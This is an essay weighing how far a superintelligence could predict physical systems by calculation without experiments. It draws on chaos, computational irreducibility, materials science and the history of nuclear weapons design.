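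Two weeks may not be the true limit for weather forecasts. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used 2020 weather records to test GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set of cases with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The method can't be used to forecast in advance, because it needs the later weather as an input.

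The adjusted conditions were also much less useful in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error by at most 21 per cent, on the fourth day. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for faults in GraphCast. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which gave a similar improvement. Calibrating any model can likewise make it fit past measurements very well by correcting the wrong thing.

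GraphCast may also lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that limits real forecasts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models do not show this growth, because their training data leave out small, fast features. They think its absence is a major reason the models forecast so well. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version with one-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days.

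The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors also have more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found more direct evidence in a simple mathematical model of chaotic weather. When they trained a network on only the large, slow variables, its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate, so leaving out detail can evidently improve a forecast of the variables that remain.

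### Avoiding chaos, correcting it and averaging over it

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems. Critics replied that, by the same reasoning, humans couldn't plan either. To establish a low limit on what a superintelligence could do, a sceptic would have to show both that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding and that every plan must eventually run into chaos, which Heninger and Johnson do not do.

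A planner can avoid relying on unpredictable facts. Heninger concedes that good pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that brings it back. The twelve-bounce limit on predicting the ball's path is correct, but it doesn't cap their scores.

Another answer is feedback, which means measuring an error and correcting it while it is still small. If a magnet could return the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would never exceed about half a millimetre. Engineers control the turbulent plasma in fusion experiments similarly. Sometimes they can stabilise a system without measuring anything. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

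Feedback works only while the controller stays in contact with the system and can correct errors faster than they grow. It is therefore more useful for a machine that runs for hours than for an explosion.

Averages are often predictable even when details are not. *Prediction* points out that the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the share of them in one half of the room normally varies by less than one part in a trillion, so the pressure is very steady. The table sorts some questions by whether they concern averages or details.

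| System | What chaos blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball between three disks | Which disk the ball hits on its thirtieth bounce | How many bounces a ball makes on average before escaping |
| Air in a room | The path of one molecule after many collisions | Pressure and temperature |
| Atmosphere | Whether it will rain in a certain town on a certain day in three months' time | The usual range of temperatures for the season |
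| Warm crystal | The exact position of every vibrating atom a second from now | Density and stiffness |

Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are predictable in fairly simple chaotic systems, but they mention two kinds that are harder to predict. In some systems, the averages themselves drift unpredictably. Others can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. A device that might do either would be a real problem for its designer.

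Even then, chaos limits experiments as well as simulations. If differences too small to control decide whether a device works, two copies that look identical may behave differently, and testing one will not show what the other will do. Testing many copies would give the odds of success, but so could running a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions, if its model were accurate and fast enough. Sceptics need computational irreducibility to argue for experiment over calculation.

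### Rule 30

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. His favourite example, Rule 30, begins with a row of white squares containing a single black one. To find the colour of a square in the next row, look at the square directly above it and at that square's two neighbours. The new square is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

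- The upper-left square is black.
- At least one of the other two squares is black.

If black is 1 and white is 0, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and soon looks like a series of coin tosses.

This system's starting row and rule are both known exactly, so better measurements would not help. The only difficulty is computing a later row, and the obvious way to do that is to compute every row before it.

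Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that much of nature is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to predict the outcome without working through the steps, and that no AI will ever "solve" science completely. The argument depends on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds roughly that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. An AI's thinking could then be no more sophisticated than the process it was trying to predict, so it would have no general way to reach the outcome in fewer steps. Wolfram adds that every irreducible process also contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, features that can be predicted with less work, and that science has mostly studied these.

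The principle is a conjecture, and so is the irreducibility of Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the middle column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its nth square always takes at least n steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a website about such problems.

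Even a proof that n steps are necessary would not rule out a method much faster than computing every row. Computing every row takes on the order of n² updates, because the rows keep getting wider. For the billionth square, that is about 10¹⁸ updates, while the proposed minimum is 10⁹.

A proof does exist for Rule 110, another of the 256 rules of this simple type. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up every computation, which theorists have proved impossible. But this proves only that some starting rows are hard to predict. If every square starts white, for example, they all stay white.

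Wolfram also tested neural networks. One with about 800,000 parameters was trained on 32 million examples of another such rule, then given new patterns to continue. It got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only vaguely right. Another network predicted how three masses move under one another's gravity (the three-body problem), and did well on simple cases but worse on complicated ones. These failures are weak evidence of irreducibility, because the networks were small and a larger or differently designed one might have found a pattern. They also had to answer in one go, whereas a superintelligence could write a program and run it.

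### What becomes predictable from further away

Engineers seldom need every detail of an irreducible process, so the more practical question is whether its averages and other large-scale features are predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 rules in their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped the squares into blocks of N, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a new rule that would predict the symbols. They counted a new rule as a success only if one step of it exactly matched N steps of the old rule for every possible starting row.

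Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three squares and counted a block as black only if all three were black. These blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Any black stretch therefore shrinks by one block at each end per step, so we can predict without running the rule that a stretch of 100 blocks will disappear after 50 steps.

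They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 they failed to coarse-grain, and they didn't know whether this was because of limited computing power or something deeper.

The result is less reassuring than the number 240 makes it seem. Many of the new rules are as complicated as the old ones, and nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 does have such a proof, but the only simple version found for it is trivial. It predicts that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. This is correct but unlikely to be useful, because a predictable feature helps a designer only if it affects whether the device works.

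Such features can also be hard to find. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) estimates that the 2004 method would take about 10²⁷ years to check blocks of seven squares. Song and Grochow's method abandons a line of search as soon as it meets a contradiction, and it completed the check on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new links between rules, all with blocks of five or six, though they do not know how to prove that no others exist. Here a better idea replaced an impossible amount of computing, which is what believers in superintelligence expect to happen often. But no one can guarantee that every system has such features.

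### Theorems about prediction

The physicist David Wolpert proved that no computer can correctly predict the future of every physical system outside it before that future happens. The theorem does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even for an infinitely fast computer. It also rules out an infallible general-purpose device for observation or control.

A simple case shows how this can be true. Suppose a computer must announce by 11 o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon, and someone has wired the lamp to do the opposite of whatever the computer announces. The computer will be wrong, however intelligent it is. Wolpert's proof is more general but uses a similar contradiction.

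The theorem rules out a predictor that is always right about everything. It still allows one that is right about a particular engine or bomb, which doesn't change its behaviour in response to a forecast, and it doesn't imply that mistakes would be common. The theorem could matter more in a contest between two AIs trying to predict each other.

Another well-known result concerns the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy a quantum system can have and the next lowest. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of forces between neighbouring particles on an infinite grid, whether there is a gap. They designed particles whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program, so that the gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that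 question for all programs.

Every real device has a finite number of particles, so a computer could in principle calculate all its energies and find the gap, though the calculation might be far too large for any machine. The theorem therefore does not make any property of a finite device uncomputable.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) explains that a spectral gap can suddenly appear or close when the grid reaches a certain size, so calculations on small grids cannot always reveal what a larger one will do. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015) describes systems that appear entirely ordinary until they reach a threshold size, which may be too large for any experiment or simulation. Small prototypes would mislead an experimenter in the same way as small simulations, but if the threshold were within reach, a full-size test would reveal the change.

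These systems are contrived, and at least some of them are fragile. Other researchers later extended the 2015 proof to chains of particles. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) showed that adding a certain extra energy term to each particle, however weak, makes the problem decidable again, because it is then enough to check chains up to a fixed length. Their result covers one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, so it does not prove that all undecidable behaviour is this fragile. But real materials are full of small imperfections, and no one has found a natural material that behaves like the ones in the proofs.

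Familiar equations can also give impossible results. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of moving fluids, sometimes give an infinite speed. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so in such cases a designer would need a finer description, perhaps one that includes molecules. These cases are rare, and engineers have used the equations successfully for well over a century.

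### The cheapest computer

The best argument for experiments is that they may be much faster than simulation, and it doesn't depend on any of these theorems. If a process has no shortcut, the only way to learn its outcome is to go through its steps, either in a computer or by experiment, which means building the real system and letting it run. If the experiment is faster, an AI that wanted the answer as quickly as possible would choose it, however intelligent the AI was.

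Simulating a physical process can take vastly longer than the process itself. Following all 10²² atoms in a gram of solid through the 10¹⁵ steps in one second of motion would take 10³⁷ updates. Even if each update took only one operation, the supercomputer Frontier, which performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, would need some 300 billion years. Realistic quantum calculations would take far longer.

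Irreducibility also limits how far one result applies to other cases. If no simple rule connects a design to its behaviour, even a small change to the design may require a new run. A designer comparing a thousand candidates might then have to build all of them.

However, even without a shortcut, a computer can simulate some processes faster than they happen, because each step may take less time to compute than to occur. Planets move so slowly that a laptop can calculate centuries of their motion in seconds, even if it has to compute every step. The argument works only where the physical steps are very fast and very numerous, as they are for atoms, and where the designer needs a result that depends on all of them. For density or stiffness, a calculation on one small piece of the crystal is enough.

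It is also hard to know that no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved irreducibility for any quantity that an engineer needs to know about a real material, and past failures to find a shortcut are weak evidence that none exists. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without simulating how proteins fold, and AI weather models skip most of the small-scale motion that older programs calculate. A superintelligence would probably find more such shortcuts.

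But the weather models learned from around 40 years of observations, and AlphaFold 2 also learned from past measurements. A new kind of device would have no such record, so an AI would have to find its shortcut from theory alone or from simulations small enough to run.

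## Why do materials keep surprising the people who model them?

Physicists have known the laws that govern ordinary matter since the late 1920s, yet they found many of its most striking properties by accident. They predicted some other properties correctly before anyone made the material. Comparing the accidental discoveries with the successful predictions gives some idea of how much a designer could do with theory alone.

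### More is different

The American physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic account of these surprises in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that everything from rocks to brains obeys the same few laws, but denies that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of interacting particles have emergent properties, which are hard to foresee from the laws governing each particle. Anderson thinks understanding these properties takes as much creativity as finding the laws did.

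His main example is broken symmetry. The laws that matter in chemistry treat left and right alike. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and it is symmetric on average because the nitrogen passes through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is too big to flip like this. All the sugar that living things make twists the same way, although the laws equally allow its mirror image.

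No calculation from the laws of physics alone could reveal the handedness of the sugar in living things, because it depends on the history of life. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* (2023) describes this as the difference between obeying laws and being determined by them. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen applies the same point to medicine. He argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, an AI could not deduce that human bodies use DNA. It might work out that such a molecule was possible, but someone would have to examine a body to learn that we use it.

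The laws of physics do imply that certain metals superconduct, or carry electric current without resistance, when cold, so physicists could in principle have derived this from the laws. But as Anderson points out, they had every law they needed for 30 years before they explained it. They also had help from experiments. A Dutch laboratory had discovered superconductivity in 1911, and in 1950 experimenters found that heavier isotopes of the same metal have to be colder to superconduct, which suggested that the vibrations of the atoms were involved. Because the 30-year delay was that of human physicists, it is weak evidence of how long a superintelligence would take.

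Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, make the stronger claim that a person locked in a room with the equation for a material could not work out its emergent rules without experiments. One of their reasons is that no computer will ever solve the equation accurately for more than about 10 particles. That prediction now looks wrong, since Zhai and colleagues have calculated the energy of a 113-electron model to about chemical accuracy.

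Their better reason is that some physical results are exact. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin sheet of electrons in a strong magnetic field has a resistance that depends only on two constants of nature. Samples of different materials, each with its own flaws, agree to about one part in ten billion. Laughlin and Pines argue that an approximate calculation could never produce such an exact result, so the exactness must come from a principle that doesn't depend on the details of the material.

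This is a good argument against finding such principles by simulation, but it does not rule out finding them by reasoning. Laughlin himself gave a theoretical explanation of the exactness in 1981, a year after its discovery. Mathematicians have since proved it for a broad class of models, and proofs are where AI has advanced fastest.

Theorists have predicted emergent behaviour before anyone had seen it. In 1962 Brian Josephson calculated that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier, and experimenters observed it within about a year. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shou-Cheng Zhang calculated that layers of mercury telluride above a certain thickness would conduct only along their edges. Experimenters confirmed this the following year. These theorists relied on emergent rules that earlier experiments had helped establish, rather than starting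 from the bare equation. Anderson thinks Josephson would probably not have found his effect without understanding broken symmetry in superconductors. An AI would have the same rules to work from, so these cases are a better guide to what it could do than the locked room is.

One question Nielsen considers fundamental is when a superintelligence could deduce emergent laws from an accurate underlying theory. He does not know the answer, but he expects that it often could. As of 2023, he knew of nobody who had derived even the standard equations for flowing water from the Schrödinger equation.

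### Why copper is soft

The strength of metals shows how a calculation can be roughly right about a perfect crystal and badly wrong about a real one. Suppose that one layer of atoms in a crystal slides over the next. In 1926 the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel assumed that the resistance rises and falls like a sine wave as each atom passes over its neighbours. If the layers are a distance a apart and the atoms within a layer are a distance b apart, the stress needed to hold the layer at a displacement x is

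τ = (G × b / 2πa) × sin(2πx / b)

where G is the metal's stiffness against this kind of sliding. The crystal gives way when the stress reaches its maximum, G × b / 2πa, which is about G/6 if a and b are similar. For copper, G is about 48 gigapascals, so the maximum is about 8 gigapascals. More careful calculations, which let the atoms move out of each other's way, reduce it to about 2.

A soft crystal of pure copper starts to deform permanently at less than 1 megapascal, a stress more than 2,000 times smaller than predicted. Over one square centimetre, the predicted stress equals a load of about 20 tonnes, and the real one equals less than 10 kilograms.

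In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed the explanation. Real crystals contain dislocations, lines where an extra half-layer of atoms ends inside the crystal. A dislocation lets one layer slip over another a row at a time, as a wrinkle moves across a carpet, so only a few bonds have to break at once. Microscopists watched dislocations move through metal in 1956. Tests in the 1950s showed that thin metal whiskers with almost no dislocations came much closer to the calculated strength.

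Both sides of the dispute can use this story. Three people worked out what was wrong with Frenkel's calculation by thinking, more than 20 years before anyone saw a dislocation move. But they knew it was wrong because of a measurement, and could not have learned that from the calculation itself.

Computing the crystal's lowest-energy state more accurately would not have revealed the problem either, because that state contains no dislocations. Forming a dislocation in copper takes several electronvolts for each atom along its length, more than 100 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so a crystal in equilibrium would contain practically none. Real metal acquires them as it solidifies and as people bend, roll or hammer it.

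Dislocations also get in each other's way, so a metal with a great many of them becomes hard again. Taylor's formula for this is

τ ≈ 0.3 × G × b × √ρ

where ρ is the total length of dislocation per unit of volume, and engineers get the 0.3 by fitting measurements. A cubic centimetre of carefully softened copper may contain 10 kilometres of dislocations, which gives a strength of about 0.4 megapascals. After heavy hammering it may contain a million kilometres, which gives about 120. As with steel that cooled at different speeds, the two pieces have the same composition, but here one is about 300 times as strong as the other. A superintelligence could simulate how dislocations move and perhaps calculate the 0.3 for itself, but it would still have to know the metal's history or measure its strength.

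### Superconductors by accident and by calculation

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM found superconductivity at about 30 kelvin in an oxide of copper, lanthanum and barium. The previous record was 23 kelvin. By 1993 other copper oxides had reached 133 kelvin. Müller had a theoretical hunch about which oxides to try, but nobody had calculated that they would superconduct.

The usual calculations could hardly have helped, because they got even the starting material wrong. Pure lanthanum copper oxide is an insulator, but the forms of density functional theory (DFT) then in use predicted a metal. The oxide's electrons repel one another so strongly that they get stuck in place, one on each copper atom. Physicists call such electrons strongly correlated, and the simple forms of DFT largely miss this effect.

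Laughlin and Pines concluded in 2000 that deduction from the basic equation had not explained these materials and probably never could, which now looks too pessimistic. In 2025 Zhi-Hao Cui, Garnet Chan and colleagues published calculations, starting from the atoms, of how strongly electrons pair up in several copper oxides. The calculations correctly reproduced how the pairing changes with pressure and with the number of copper-oxygen layers. Experimenters had known both trends for decades, so the calculations explained them after the fact. They also did not give the temperature at which each material starts to superconduct.

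Theory predicted only part of how twisted graphene behaves. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 2011 Rafi Bistritzer and Allan MacDonald calculated that if one sheet were laid on another at an angle of about 1.1 degrees, some electrons would have flat bands, meaning that their energy would barely depend on their momentum. Such electrons move very slowly, so the repulsion between them matters much more than usual. The repeating pattern contains more than 10,000 atoms, but Bistritzer and MacDonald avoided most of the computation by using a simplified model of the two sheets.

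In 2018 Pablo Jarillo-Herrero's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the structure and found that it superconducts below 1.7 kelvin. Experimenters knew from the theory where something interesting might happen, but the superconductivity was a surprise.

In July 2023 a team in Seoul wrongly claimed that LK-99, a lead mineral with some copper added, superconducted at room temperature and normal pressure. Within days Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted DFT calculations that showed flat bands, which many people took as support for the claim. But flat bands do not prove superconductivity. The calculations also assumed that the copper atoms were arranged in an orderly way in one particular position, which was not the lowest-energy one.

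By the middle of August, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals of the material and found that they were transparent insulators. The sudden drop in resistance that the Seoul team saw came from an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes structure at about 104 degrees Celsius. The calculation was for an ideal crystal, which the Seoul team did not have.

The greatest successes involve compounds of hydrogen under enormous pressure. In these, as in ordinary metals, electrons pair up with the help of vibrating atoms. A standard formula gives the temperature below which such a material superconducts:

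T ≈ (ω / 1.2) × exp[−1.04 × (1 + λ) / (λ − μ × (1 + 0.62λ))]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly the electrons interact with the vibrations. Both come from DFT. μ measures how much the electrons' repulsion weakens the pairing, and theorists usually set it between 0.10 and 0.13 because those values work for known superconductors.

In 2014 Defang Duan and colleagues at Jilin University in China calculated how a compound with three hydrogen atoms for each sulphur atom would behave under high pressure. They found ω to be about 1,335 kelvin and λ about 2.19. With these values, the formula gives a superconducting transition temperature of 204 kelvin if μ is 0.10 and 191 kelvin if it is 0.13. In 2015 Mikhail Eremets and colleagues in Mainz, Germany, reported a transition at 203 kelvin.

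The prediction was not purely first-principles, because the value of μ came from experience with other materials. But changing μ from 0.10 to 0.13 lowers the prediction by only 6 per cent. Hydrogen sulphide is easier to predict because of the same strong interaction that makes it such a good superconductor. In a material with a λ of only 0.5, the same change in μ would lower the prediction by 40 per cent.

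The experimenters had set out to test a different calculation, which gave about 80 kelvin for ordinary hydrogen sulphide, with two hydrogen atoms. But their sample broke down into the compound that Duan's group had described. Anyone who relied only on the 80-kelvin calculation would have been wrong by more than 100 kelvin, because it assumed the wrong compound.

Predictions for other hydrogen compounds have mostly come out slightly too high:

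| Compound | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide (H₃S) | 191–204 K (2014) | 203 K (2015) |
| Calcium hydride (CaH₆) | 220–235 K (2012) | 215 K (2022) |
| Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) | 274–286 K (2017) | 250 K (2019) |
| Lanthanum-scandium hydride (LaSc₂H₂₄) | up to 331 K (2024) | up to 298 K (2025) |

The last measurement is about 25 degrees Celsius, which is room temperature, but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Errors of around 10 per cent are impressive for materials that did not exist when theorists made the predictions. But the table leaves out compounds that nobody has managed to make. In 2017, theorists predicted that a yttrium hydride, YH₁₀, would superconduct above 300 kelvin, but experimenters who tried to make it got other yttrium hydrides that superconduct at lower temperatures.

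People also seem to have missed discoveries they already had the methods to make. Chemists had known the simple compound magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but in 2001 a Japanese group surprised the field by finding that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. Theorists explained this within months using existing methods, and they could have predicted it years earlier if anyone had thought to run the calculation. A superintelligence could run such calculations on every known compound.

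### The drug that changed its crystals

In 1996 Abbott Laboratories began selling capsules of ritonavir, a drug against HIV. Two years later a different crystal form of the drug appeared during manufacture. It was more stable and less soluble, so the capsules no longer dissolved properly, and Abbott had to withdraw them. *Accurate and efficient representation of intramolecular energy* (2025) names DPC 961 and rotigotine as two other drugs with the same problem.

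Ritonavir was a failure of experiment as well as theory, because Abbott had developed, tested and sold the drug before it saw the second crystal form. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* (Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that today's methods of crystal structure prediction would have revealed that more stable forms existed. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because the researchers already knew the answer. Still, a calculation can consider forms that have never crystallised. *How crystal structure prediction can impact small-molecule pharmaceutical development* (Iuzzolino, 2025) says the method can identify a more stable form years before the right conditions produce it.

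Blind tests are a fairer measure. Since 1999 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has repeatedly given researchers molecules' chemical diagrams and asked them to predict the crystal structures, keeping the measured ones secret. Reutzel-Edens and Hunnisett (2025) recall in *The 7th Blind Test of CSP Methods* that people once considered the task impossible.

*The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first half of the latest test, which ran from 2020 to 2022. Each group could submit up to 1,500 candidate structures for each compound, and scored a hit if any matched a measured form.

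| Compound | Groups that tried | Groups that found each known form |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule for electronics, with silicon and iodine | 14 | 6 |
| Small molecule, three in each repeating unit | 19 | 1 |
| Cannabinol crystallised with a second molecule | 13 | 2 and 3 |
| Small agricultural chemical | 17 | 10, 9 and 0 |
| Large, flexible drug molecule | 13 | 3 and 2 |
| Salt of an antibiotic | 14 | 5 and 4 |

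The table omits a copper compound because another team published its structure during the test. For the other six compounds, the groups found a form in 45 of 164 attempts, or 27 per cent. Results varied widely between groups. One team, led by Marcus Neumann, generated a correct structure for every compound, and another missed only the small molecule whose crystal has three copies in each repeating unit. These two teams' results matter more than the average to a designer who can choose the best method.

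The test also shows what makes these structures hard to predict. Only 7 of the 19 groups that attempted that small molecule submitted any structures with three molecules in each repeating unit, because such a large search takes a lot of computing. The groups used more than 46 million core-hours in all. No group found the third form of the agricultural chemical, which contains empty channels and forms only around certain solvents that the groups had not been told about.

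Even when a method generates the right structure among 1,500 candidates, a manufacturer still needs to know which one is the most stable. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction: structure ranking methods* (2024) reports on this ranking step. Two crystal forms of the same molecule typically differ in energy by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole. Good DFT calculations have an error of about 3 kilojoules per mole, and chemical accuracy, at about 4, would not be enough to rank the forms.

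For the antibiotic salt, every group that used DFT on the full crystal correctly ranked the more stable of the two known forms first. For the large drug molecule, no method put either known form within 3 kilojoules per mole of the lowest energy. The calculations may be wrong, or there may be a more stable form that nobody has made yet. By one estimate, chemists have not found the most stable form of 15 to 45 per cent of drugs in late development.

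In one case a calculation corrected an experimental result. The organisers had worked out a room-temperature structure for the drug molecule from X-ray measurements on a powder. Every group's calculations moved the atoms away from that structure. Neumann's team proposed a different one that agreed better with both the X-ray data and a separate magnetic measurement.

Newer methods make it easier to generate candidates. *Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction from Conditional Flow on the Unit Cells* (October 2026) presents a learned model that produced the known structure for 83 of 84 crystals. The test excluded 16 of an original 100 crystals because they were too complicated for the method, and the structures of the remaining 84 were already public. The one it missed is a form of ROY, a compound known for its many crystal forms. The result covers only generation, so ranking the candidates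 remains a problem.

Even a perfect ranking would not predict which form will appear in a given experiment. Standard methods compare the energies of finished crystals without modelling how crystals start and grow. The first attempt to crystallise the antibiotic salt gave one form, but every later attempt, including exact repeats of the first, gave the other.

### Which predictions hold up

Strong correlation is the best single explanation of where calculations fail. It is present in the copper oxides and twisted graphene but not in the hydrides and magnesium diboride, which are easier to model. A simple composition helps less than one might expect, since twisted graphene is harder to model than the record-holding hydride even though it contains only carbon and the hydride contains three elements. The number of arrangements the atoms could plausibly take matters more, which is why a large,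 flexible molecule made of common elements is so hard to model. *OXtal* (2025), which presents another learned model for crystals, says that flexible molecules were already the main bottleneck in the sixth blind test.

Predictions also do better when a material reaches equilibrium, because modelers can then search for the state with the lowest energy. Experimenters usually heat hydrides with a laser while squeezing them, which helps the atoms settle into stable arrangements. Ritonavir had stayed in a less stable form for years, but nobody had done the calculations to look for a more stable one. Hammered copper never reaches its lowest-energy state, so calculating that state would have described a different structure from the one in the actual metal.

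Defects affect some properties much more than others. Laughlin and Pines note that ordinary non-magnetic impurities barely affect conventional superconductors, and they see such insensitivity as a limit on what anyone can learn about the underlying laws. It helps a designer, though, who can calculate such a property without knowing the details of the sample.

The temperature at which a hydride superconductor loses its resistance depends mainly on its ideal crystal structure, and theorists have predicted it to within about 10 per cent. But the current it can carry in a strong magnetic field depends on defects, which hold the magnetic field lines in place inside the material. If the lines move, resistance returns. Engineers therefore add defects to superconducting wire and measure the finished wire to find out how much current it can carry.

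## What did nuclear tests reveal that calculation had missed?

The history of nuclear weapons is one of the best records for judging whether calculation can replace tests. The weapons' designers, who included some of the most capable physicists of the twentieth century, usually predicted a bomb's yield before setting it off. Yield is the energy the explosion releases, measured in tons of TNT, kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons).

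### A wrong number in 1940

In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 an explosive chain reaction would need. Their answer was too small by a factor of more than 70 (Chadwick 2021, *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*). Their reasoning was sound, but their figure for how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus was about eight times too high. They seem to have taken it from a Paris measurement that counted every kind of collision in natural uranium.

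Merle Tuve had already made a more relevant measurement in Washington, and Frisch and Peierls knew the famous paper that reported it. His result implied a value about a third of the true one. James Chadwick, then Britain's leading nuclear physicist, noticed the conflict. He also suspected that Tuve's result was too low, because it was so far below a theoretical ceiling set by the size of the nucleus. That ceiling was about 40 per cent above the true value.

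By reading and thinking, James Chadwick could narrow the figure to a range whose top was about four times its bottom. A superintelligence with the same papers could have done this almost at once. Chadwick started a programme of measurements in Liverpool to narrow the range further.

When Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, opened in 1943, the errors in important nuclear data often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent. By 1945 measurements had reduced many of them to less than 5 or 10 per cent. The laboratory's first estimates of how much material it needed were nevertheless close to the final ones, because one figure was too high, another was too low, and the errors happened to cancel, which nobody could have known from the calculation alone.

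### Two setbacks in 1944

Los Alamos first planned to use uranium and plutonium in bombs of the same type. Plutonium was so new that the earliest measurements used tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group tested plutonium from an experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that its nuclei split on their own much more often than those in the cyclotron samples. Some of the plutonium had absorbed an extra neutron in the reactor and become another isotope, plutonium-240. In the planned plutonium bomb, Thin Man, stray neutrons from this isotope would probably have started the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would have blown itself apart with little effect.

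Los Alamos abandoned Thin Man on 17 July 1944, according to the US Department of Energy, and turned to implosion, a harder method that it had treated as a low priority. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up extra neutrons, but nobody could have calculated how often the resulting nuclei would split on their own. A nucleus splits this way by passing through an energy barrier, and the rate depends exponentially on the barrier's height and width, so even a small error in the theory of the nucleus produces an enormous error in the rate.

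The second setback came on 26 September, when the first full-scale plutonium reactor started up at Hanford in Washington State. Within hours its power began to fall, and then the chain reaction stopped. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the reactor, plotted the readings that night and realised that a radioactive substance must be responsible. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler then suggested that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon, which absorbs neutrons, and Enrico Fermi confirmed this by calculation.

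Wheeler had warned that xenon or similar elements might "poison" the reaction, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. The size of the effect was still a surprise. Xenon-135, the isotope responsible, absorbs slow neutrons far more strongly than almost any other nucleus, and no theory of the time could have predicted that. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* explains that earlier reactors had not revealed the effect because they ran at too little power.

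The reactor could still run because it had room for extra fuel. By one account, Fermi thought 1,500 fuel tubes would be enough, but DuPont had built about 2,000. The extra fuel overcame the xenon, and the reactor settled at a steady power with around 1,950 tubes in use. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some scientists had objected to the extra tubes as excessive caution. If the xenon had absorbed slightly more neutrons, even 2,000 tubes would not have been enough.

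The Hanford team found the cause quickly once they had a few hours of readings, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a good mind can learn a lot from little data. But the readings had to come from a reactor running at high power, and nobody had built one before.

### Too much and too little in 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their energy from fusing light nuclei. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, so their calculation left out a reaction that greatly increased the yield.

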